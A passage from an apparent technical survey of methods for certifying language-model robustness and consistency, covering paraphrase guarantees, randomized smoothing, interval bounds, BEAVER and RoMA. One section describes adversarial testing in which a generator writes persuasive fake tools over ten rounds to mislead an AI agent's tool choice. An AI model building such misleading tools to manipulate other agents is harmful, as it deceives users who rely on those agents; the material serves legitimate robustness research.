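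They model paraphrasing as a *Markov kernel*, a rule that assigns each question x a probability distribution T(· | x) over paraphrases. Their guarantee for reworded questions needs a condition called distributional closedness, which means that T(· | x′) = T(· | x) whenever x′ is a paraphrase of x. The six paraphrases then have the same distribution whether the system starts from the original question or a rewording, so the scores remain exchangeable.

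This is a much stronger condition than preserving the meaning. If a generator makes each sentence slightly more formal, its paraphrases of a paraphrase will be more formal than its paraphrases of the original, even if the meaning never changes.

Xin and colleagues also prove a version for generators that nearly meet the condition. If the average total variation distance between T(· | x′) and T(· | x) is at most ε, and the score uses m paraphrases, the probability that the set contains the correct answer changes by at most mε. The bound grows with m because the differences can add up over the draws. With six paraphrases and ε = 0.02, that probability could fall from 90% to 78%. As with users and generators, ε is hard to estimate from samples. Xin and colleagues state that neither theorem establishes that their own system meets the theorem's assumptions. Their system uses one procedure to reword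 the test questions and another, which removes duplicates, to write the six paraphrases.

Their experiments show what happens in practice. They trained and calibrated the system on original questions, then tested it on reworded ones with a target of 90%:

| Dataset | Share of sets with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5% |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 89.1% |
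| HellaSwag (common sense) | 89.5% |
| HaluDialogue (choosing a reply) | 87.6% |
| HaluSummarization (choosing a summary) | 93.1% |

These are averages over three runs. Other experiments in the paper give 87.1% and 92.1% for MMLU, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. When Xin and colleagues reworded the training and calibration questions too, coverage on MMLU was 89.9%. A consistency certificate is likewise most reliable when the tester samples from the distribution where the certificate will be used.

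A large shift in the scores doesn't always cause a large loss of coverage, because the loss depends on how many scores cross the cutoff. The scores shifted most on HaluDialogue, where the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.135, but coverage fell by only 2.7 percentage points. On MMLU, the gap was 0.059 and coverage fell by 4.5 points. Similarly, total variation distance limits how much worse users can fare, but the actual difference depends on whether users favor the wordings that the target model handles badly.

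Coverage also differs from consistency, because two sets can both contain the correct answer and still differ. Xin and colleagues counted how many answers entered or left the set when a question was reworded. The average was 0.36 with the language model's own probabilities, 0.20 with the classifier, and 0.17 with a classifier also trained on paraphrases and averaged over six of them. Averaging the model's own probabilities over six paraphrases made the sets less stable, raising the average to 0.58. Their guarantee doesn't limit any of these numbers.

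### A generator that reacts to the target model

Unlike the generators described so far, the one in LLMCert-T reacts to the target model's answers. For each request to the AI agent, a search program picks the 10 most relevant tools, such as a calendar or an email search, from a pool of 300. The target model then reads their descriptions and chooses one.

In each trial, the certifier adds misleading tools to the pool over as many as ten rounds:

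1. The certifier draws a user request.
2. The generator, usually Gemma 3 4B, writes five tools that exist only as names and descriptions. One example is "TimeBridge Pro [official]", which claims to book meeting rooms but does nothing.
3. The target model chooses a tool, and a judge decides whether the choice is suitable.
4. If it is, the generator learns which tool the target model chose and writes five more persuasive ones, which replace the previous five.
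5. The trial succeeds if the target model chooses a suitable tool in all ten rounds. The first unsuitable choice ends it as a failure.

Although the rounds in a trial depend on one another, the trials are independent because each one counts as a single success or failure and starts with a new draw and a generator that has no memory of earlier trials. If the generator carried what it had learned from one trial to the next, later trials would be harder and the binomial formula would no longer apply.

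Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per test, in five batches of 200. In the test with misleading tools like TimeBridge Pro, the batches' success rates ranged from 13% to 21%, about the spread expected from chance alone. The overall rate was about 18%, and the 95% upper bound was 20%.

This is an upper bound on success, so it certifies that the agent is fragile. Certifying consistency requires an upper bound on failure, which would be about 84% from the same trials. To certify consistency with a generator that reacts to answers, a tester could show it each answer before it writes the next paraphrase, and count a trial as changed if any of ten answers changed. This would bound the chance of at least one change in ten rounds, not the rate of change per paraphrase.

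Yeon and colleagues then kept the target model, the number of rounds and the number of generator queries the same and changed only how the certifier wrote the tools. One alternative repeatedly altered the tools without learning what the target model had chosen. The other wrote many tools in parallel and kept those that the search program ranked highest. The table gives the upper bounds on success for Llama-3.1-8B:

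| Test | Generator reacts to choices | Repeated changes, no feedback | Best of many, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tools | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| Near-copies that crowd out suitable tools | 20% | 24% | 27% |
| Tools that demand excessive permissions | 65% | 79% | 86% |
| Descriptions that provoke a refusal | 73% | 84% | 89% |
| Tools for a related but different task | 75% | 89% | 93% |

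The bounds of 20%, 37% and 43% are compatible because each covers a different distribution of tools. A reader who saw only one could easily mistake it for a property of the target model. Feedback made less difference for near-copies, probably because these work mainly by fooling the search program, whereas the feedback is about the target model's choices.

In the two columns without feedback, the bounds for the last two tests are higher than 81%, the upper bound for a single choice from the original pool. This is puzzling because misleading tools shouldn't make the agent more successful, especially over ten rounds. The alternatives may have differed in some other way, such as how Yeon and colleagues scored the trials, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

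Requiring ten correct choices instead of one explains little of the fall from 81% to 20% by itself, since ten rounds in the test with tools for a related task lowered the bound only to 75%. The number of added tools matters more. The bound for misleading tools was 39% with one tool per round and 9% with ten. Smaller details of the generator had little effect. Doubling the list of labels such as "[official]" gave a bound of 18%, and letting the generator see all earlier choices instead of just the latest gave 19%.

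None of these bounds estimates how often an agent fails with real collections of tools. The generator is instructed to write persuasive tools, and nobody has measured how common such tools are. Yeon and colleagues call the distribution realistic because an outside publisher could add these tools, but that shows only that the tools are possible.

### Comparing generator models

Yeon and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four generators and four target models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. They report that the upper bounds fell to about 20% for all pairs on the two hardest tests. The lower bounds on the original pool were 69% to 75%, so their average gap of 61 percentage points on the misleading tools implies an even lower average upper bound. The choice of generator mattered more for excessive permissions. Llama did moderately well against tools written by Phi-4, but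 Mistral did much worse.

Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the four generators, was the strongest on average. For these tests, the instructions and feedback may matter more than the size of the model that writes the tools.

A reacting generator makes it harder to compare target models, because each one faces variants tailored to its own choices, and a difference between their bounds may come from the tests. Yeon and colleagues also tried frozen tools, which the generator refined against one target model over ten rounds and the certifier then gave to the others unchanged. The upper bounds on success were between 32% and 55%, higher than the usual 20%. However, the paper's cost figures for Gemini list only one choice per trial in these runs, so the comparison may be between one choice and ten. Tools tailored to one model still seem to work on others, since the bound for Llama was 35% to 47% with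 frozen tools refined against other models and 50% with a single round of new tools.

To compare consistency fairly, a tester can use a generator that does not use the target models' answers and give every target model the same random sample of variants. The results are then dependent across models, but the draws for each model are still independent, so each model's bound remains valid.

### Using one model as both generator and target

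The same model can write the variants and answer them without invalidating the bound, as long as every paraphrase and every answer comes from a separate session. However, the variants may not cover the wordings people use. The model writes wordings to which it assigns high probability, and it may handle those better than the ones people write. If it also checks whether the paraphrases are equivalent, it may reject exactly the ones it misinterprets.

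The evidence for such an advantage is inconclusive. In Faghih and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, checked them and was one of the 13 target models. On both mathematics sets, its original verdict differed from the majority verdict less often than any other model's did (2.7% on GSM8K and 4.1% on MATH-500). But it was also the most accurate model on both sets with the original wordings, which could explain the result. On TruthfulQA, the two verdicts differed more often for GPT-4.1-mini (11.1%) than for GPT-4.1 (9.1%).

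Xin and colleagues used Qwen3-8B both to write the paraphrases and to answer them, then had Llama-3.1-8B write the paraphrases instead. Coverage stayed near 90%. This doesn't show that the choice of generator is unimportant, because they recalibrated the system with the new paraphrases, which would hide most differences between the generators.

A direct test would have two models each write variants and answer both sets, then check whether each model does better on its own variants. Without such a test, it is safer to follow Chataigner and colleagues, who avoided bias by not testing the models that wrote their variants.

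A tester can also depend less on any one generator by choosing at random among several for each draw. The draws remain independent, and the certificate covers the mixture. With three equally likely generators, the probability of any wording under one generator is at most three times its probability under the mixture. A 3.9% limit on the mixture therefore implies an 11.7% limit for every generator in it.

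## How sampling certificates differ from worst-case proofs

Let S be a set of variants, D the variant distribution and ε the certified limit. The claims behind a worst-case proof and a sampling certificate are:

- **Worst-case proof:** for every variant in S, the target model's answer agrees with the reference answer.
- **Sampling certificate:** with 95% confidence, a variant drawn from D gets a changed answer with probability at most ε.

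Suppose S contains a million variants and D makes them all equally likely. A 1% limit then permits up to 10,000 variants that change the answer. To rule out even one such variant at 95% confidence, a tester needs about three million draws with no changes, because random draws repeat some variants and miss others. If the model is deterministic, the tester can instead run each variant once, which takes only a million runs.

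### Single failures and repeated tries

One changed answer refutes the worst-case claim, but not a 1% limit on the probability of a changed answer. To refute that limit, a critic would have to find failing variants with a combined probability above 1%. A single variant is enough only if the generator produces it more than 1% of the time.

Even a low rate of changed answers can affect a user who tries many wordings. At a rate of 1%, a user who tries 100 independent variants has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one change. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a rate no higher than about 0.05%, and certifying that rate requires 5,841 draws with no change. Even then, the certificate doesn't protect against someone who chooses wordings to find a failure. A worst-case proof holds however many variants people try and however they choose them.

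A proof also doesn't depend on the variant distribution, so it still holds for every wording in S if users favor different wordings from the generator. But it doesn't cover wordings outside S, and S is often just a list of permitted word swaps. A proof for a narrow set can therefore be less useful than a certificate for a broad distribution. For example, if only 70% of a generator's paraphrases belong to S, a proof for S bounds the inconsistency rate at 30%, whereas sampling might bound it at 4%.

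### Testing every variant

A tester who sees only inputs and outputs generally can't prove a worst-case claim without running every variant, because a model that fails only on a skipped variant looks exactly like one that never fails. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a lower bound showing that, in the worst case, a sound black-box verifier needs about as many queries as there are inputs.

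Full testing is therefore practical only for small sets. If each of ten words has ten possible forms, there are ten billion combinations. Single edits are much easier to test exhaustively because their number grows in proportion to the length of the text. A sentence with 60 letters has 60 × 25 = 1,500 versions with one wrong letter.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, tested all single-character typos in 1,821 sentences. They used two versions of BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, trained to label sentences as positive or negative. The versions labelled 94.61% and 93.84% of the misspelled sentences correctly. An earlier estimate, from 500 typos in each of 500 sentences, gave 94.44% and 93.94%, within 0.2 percentage points of the full results.

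The full count gives the exact failure rate and shows that the worst-case claim is false for every sentence with at least one damaging typo.

### Interval bound propagation

To prove a claim about a large set without running every variant, a tester has to analyze the model's internal calculations. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, did this for film reviews in which any word could give way to a similar one. The median review had 10³¹ possible versions. Their method, interval bound propagation, has three steps:

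1. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. For each position in the review, the method finds the smallest and largest value of every number across all the permitted words. These ranges form a box that contains every substitute.
2. For each layer of the network, the method computes the smallest and largest values that the layer could produce from those ranges.
3. At the last layer, it checks whether the correct label wins even with the least favorable values. If so, no combination of substitutions can change the label.

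This takes little more computation than running the model normally. A box also contains points that don't correspond to any word, so the method may fail to prove some true claims, but any claim it does prove is true.

The main weakness of interval propagation is that the ranges become too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give a small example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results. The x₂ terms cancel, so the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval propagation uses only the range of each intermediate result, −2 to 2, and ignores their shared dependence on x₂, so it puts the sum between −4 and 4.

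Such errors multiply from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced part of a tighter calculation with intervals, the computed limits moved by 4 to 6 units in a four-layer network and by 750 to 790 in a six-layer one.

Jia and colleagues kept the ranges narrow by training their models to have good worst-case bounds. When they then searched for damaging substitutions in the reviews, accuracy was 75% for their models, 8% for normally trained ones and 35% for models trained on extra reworded examples. Because a search can miss failures, the share of reviews with a proof may be lower than 75%. The networks were also tiny by current standards. The simplest averaged the word vectors and passed the result through two layers.

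The method didn't work on larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) adds that these methods don't apply to models that split words into pieces, as current language models do. One likely difficulty is that a synonym may split into a different number of pieces, which shifts the position of everything after it.

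Tighter methods exist, but they need much more memory. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, verifying a network with about 4 gigabytes of weights used 27 gigabytes of memory. Exact verification is also NP-complete for a common type of network, so the known algorithms can take exponential time. For a chatbot, a proof would have to cover every word of the reply, since each word affects the next.

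### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses random samples but gives a guarantee for every edit up to a certain size. It replaces the model with a system that makes many randomly altered copies of the prompt, runs the original model on each one and reports the most common answer.

Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. The new system makes 1,000 copies of a 40-word review and hides each word in each copy independently with probability 80%. The model labels 980 of the copies positive. By the Clopper–Pearson method, the probability that the model labels such a copy positive is at least 97%, with 95% confidence.

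Now someone replaces the word "funny" with any other word:

1. In 80% of copies, the system hides that position. Those copies have the same distribution for both reviews, so the model treats them the same way.
2. In the other 20%, the new word is visible. At worst, the model labels all of those copies negative.
3. The probability of a positive label can therefore fall by at most 20 percentage points, from 97% to 77%. Positive remains the majority label.

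If someone replaces two words, the system hides both in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of copies. The probability can then fall by at most 36 points, to 61%. With three replacements it could fall to 48%, so the guarantee stops at two. In general, if the system hides each word with probability β and d words change, then

p(edited) ≥ p(original) − (1 − βᵈ).

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proves this formula. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the 1,000 runs in this example cover about 700 billion edited reviews. The 95% confidence applies to all of them at once, because the tester estimated only one unknown number, p(original), and calculated the rest from it.

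The guarantee applies only to the voting system, not to the original model. The voting system also needs more computation because every answer requires many runs, and a vote over few copies can give the wrong label by chance. If the true probability of a positive label is 61%, a vote over 101 copies gives the wrong label about 1% of the time.

A more basic problem is that the guarantee covers all replacements, including those that change the meaning. If the review calls the film "very funny" and an edit changes this to "not funny", the certified system may still have to answer "positive". Chen and colleagues point out that if a given number of edits can remove the meaning that supports an answer, a correct system can't keep that answer under every possible set of that many edits.

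### A million samples per prompt

Chen and colleagues applied smoothing to safety detectors, which are language models that label requests safe or unsafe. For each of 50 harmful requests, they computed a *certified radius*, the largest number of changed tokens that the guarantee covers. The smoothed GPT-4o detector had an average radius of 2.00 when the system hid tokens and 2.02 when it replaced them at random. They estimated by hand that about 2.12 changes were possible, on average, before a request could lose its harmful meaning.

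These radii depend on an unusually low threshold. The system altered only 10% of the tokens, because short requests become unreadable if it alters many more. But when β is 0.1, a single edit can reduce the probability of an "unsafe" label by up to 90 percentage points, so a majority vote would give no guarantee. Chen and colleagues instead counted a request as unsafe if the detector flagged more than 0.0046% of its copies, a threshold they chose by testing harmless prompts. When they recomputed the radii for six configurations with a threshold of 10%, the average fell from about 1.6 to zero.

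The low threshold also explains why the tests needed a million samples per prompt. Covering four hidden-token edits requires an original probability above 99.99%, and confirming that takes tens of thousands of copies with almost no exceptions. Five edits cannot be certified even if the detector flags every copy, because 0.1⁵ is 0.001%, which is below the threshold. The full set of tests, with 50 prompts per configuration, took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

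The guarantee covers replacements but not insertions or deletions. It therefore excludes prompts with added irrelevant sentences and most paraphrases, because both change the number of words.

### Smoothing with synonyms

A model may struggle with prompts that are missing most of their words, so *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fills the gaps with synonyms. It first asks a language model to pick out the most important words and drops the others. It then makes 1,000 copies with random synonym substitutions, groups them by meaning and keeps only the largest group. The target model, GPT-3.5, answers those copies, and *CluCERT* takes the most common answer.

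| Task | Hiding words | Filling gaps with a language model | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News (news topics) | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

The table shows the average certified radius, measured in words, over 2,000 examples per task. CluCERT was also about 6.8 times faster than the method in the middle column, mainly because it takes most synonyms from a dictionary.

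The guarantee is harder to justify than the one for hidden words, which works because a hidden "funny" and a hidden "awful" look identical. "Funny" and "awful" have different synonyms, so the original word can still be inferred from a copy. Wang and colleagues account for the repair step by multiplying the largest possible change in probability by a stability factor γ between 0 and 1. The bound is valid only if γ is large enough for the model and synonyms used.

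The other two steps also raise doubts. CluCERT's radius counts edits to the shortened text, but changing one word of the original could change which words the language model keeps, so the shortened text might differ in several places. Grouping the copies also breaks the independence that the Clopper–Pearson method needs, because whether one copy stays depends on the others. The radii are therefore probably better read as estimates than as guarantees.

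### BEAVER

All the sampling methods so far draw responses at random when the model's output is random. BEAVER, a tool by Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), avoids this for a single prompt by reading the model's exact next-token probabilities and adding up the probabilities of whole responses.

Suppose BEAVER finds that the model replies "3" to the shirt problem with probability 80% and "4" with probability 5%. The other 15% belongs to replies that BEAVER hasn't followed to the end, so the probability of a correct reply is between 80% and 95%. BEAVER next extends the most probable unfinished reply, perhaps one that begins "The answer is". If this adds 9 percentage points of correct replies, the range narrows to between 89% and 95%.

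The range is certain to be correct at every step, not just correct at some confidence level, so the user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that extending the most probable reply first takes the fewest model runs to resolve every reply above a chosen probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses a similar search but bounds the probability of harm only from below, so it can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

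Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a bad response was above 10%. For toxic text, their method, BEAVER, identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method, with less than a quarter of the model runs.

That comparison favors BEAVER, because the sampling method also had to avoid any chance of error. It added up the probabilities of the distinct responses it had seen, so repeats didn't help. An ordinary confidence interval would have done much better. For Gemma-3-12B, toxic responses had at least 68% of the probability on average. The budget allowed at least 78 responses per prompt, and if 53 of 78 were toxic, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the toxic rate would easily be above 10% at 95% confidence.

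### From one prompt to 300

To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 for each task. Each combined a request with a random system prompt designed to provoke bad behavior. BEAVER examined each prompt, and Clopper–Pearson turned the number of risky ones into a lower limit. The results hold with 95% confidence:

| Task | Share of prompts that are risky |
|---|---|
| Leaked addresses | at least 42% for every model |
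| Insecure code | at least 27% for every model, and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B |
| Toxic text | at least 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B and 83–90% for the other three |

These are lower limits because the researchers count prompts that BEAVER leaves unresolved as not risky. An upper limit requires counting them as risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, 54 prompts were risky, 142 were safe and 104 were unresolved. The true share of risky prompts could be anywhere from about 14% to 58%.

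### Could BEAVER certify consistency?

BEAVER needs a deterministic judge whose only input is a single response. This is possible when there is a fixed reference answer. For the shirt problem, the judge can check whether the final number is 3. BEAVER can't use a judge that compares the answers to two variants, because that judge needs both responses.

A tester could draw 300 paraphrases and use BEAVER to bound the probability of a changed answer for each. Suppose this probability is at most 10% for 288 paraphrases and above 10% for 4, while the other 8 remain unresolved. Counting all 12 as unstable gives a 95% upper limit of 6.4% on the share of unstable wordings. Running the model once per paraphrase can't support that claim, because a single run can't show whether a wording always fails or only fails occasionally.

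BEAVER is less useful for the overall inconsistency rate, because one random answer per paraphrase already gives a valid Clopper–Pearson limit. With BEAVER, the tester would get a probability instead of a yes-or-no result for each paraphrase, and Hoeffding's inequality would add 7.1 percentage points to the average for 300 paraphrases. The exact probabilities are more useful for measuring how much of the inconsistency comes from wording and how much from chance.

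The unresolved cases could also be a problem. On insecure code, 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts remained unresolved, depending on the model, so no upper limit could be below 40%. Short factual answers should be easier, since most of the probability usually falls on a few replies.

Long answers are much harder to handle because the number of possible replies grows quickly with length. Wadhwa and colleagues limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. For two such models, they sampled the reasoning at random and used BEAVER only on the final answer, so the results again include sampling error. BEAVER also works only at a temperature of 1 and requires the model's token probabilities, so an outsider can't use it on most commercial models.

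### RoMA and the normal curve

RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, tries to estimate very low failure rates from a small sample. It records how close the model comes to changing its answer, as well as whether the answer changes. Levy and colleagues adapted it to language models that act as classifiers:

1. They make up to 1,000 variants of a sentence by swapping words for similar ones.
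2. For each variant, they record the model's confidence in its second choice.
3. They test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, a mathematical transformation may correct the shape.
4. They use the fitted normal curve to calculate how often the second choice would overtake the first.

Suppose the second choice has an average confidence of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and needs 0.50 to win. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the normal curve gives a failure rate of about one in a billion. After 1,000 variants with no failures, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a billion would take three billion variants with no failures.

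The difference comes entirely from the assumption about the curve. A sample of 1,000 rarely contains scores much more than three standard deviations from the average, so it can't confirm the curve's shape six standard deviations out. If one variant in 10,000 confuses the model completely, the sample has a 90% chance of containing no such variant. The scores could then pass the test for normality, and RoMA would give a rate 100,000 times too low.

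The assumption also fails fairly often in ordinary cases. With word swaps, the scores passed the test for 82% of sentences with one version of BERT and 75% with the other. With typos, the scores failed the test even after the transformation. The typo estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the full count, but the guarantee no longer applied.

### RoMA compared with exact counting

Levy and colleagues also compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm for small networks that process numbers rather than text. Exact Count splits the range of possible inputs into smaller and smaller regions until each one is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. This gives the exact failure rate, and a rate of zero amounts to a worst-case proof.

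| Network | Exact share of safe inputs | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 79.12% | 79.24% |
| Model_2_56 | 44.56% | 45.56% |
| Model_2_68 | 31.80% | 32.06% |
| Model_5_09 | 89.40% | 90.36% |
| Model_5_50 | 49.67% | 49.52% |
| Model_5_95 | 4.65% | 4.59% |

The largest error was one percentage point. On six other networks, Exact Count didn't finish within 24 hours, while RoMA took 8 to 16 minutes. Five of those six were aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only about 300 neurons each.

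This is good evidence that RoMA works when failures are common, but weak evidence that it works when they are rare, since every network with an exact result failed on more than 10% of inputs. The two largest errors also made the networks look safer than they were. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when the failure rate is 50%, but it would invalidate a certificate with a 1% limit.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using RoMA for regulatory certificates modeled on aviation's limit of one failure per billion operating hours. They suggest averaging RoMA's results over many inputs and bounding the error with Hoeffding's inequality. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ inputs, so such a certificate isn't feasible this way.

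Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold when the scores aren't normal, and that it covers random changes rather than deliberate attacks. One of their remedies is to switch to a related type of change for which the scores are normal, such as from typos to word swaps. The certificate would then cover word swaps but not typos. Their other remedy is to test every variant, which avoids the normality assumption but works only for small sets.
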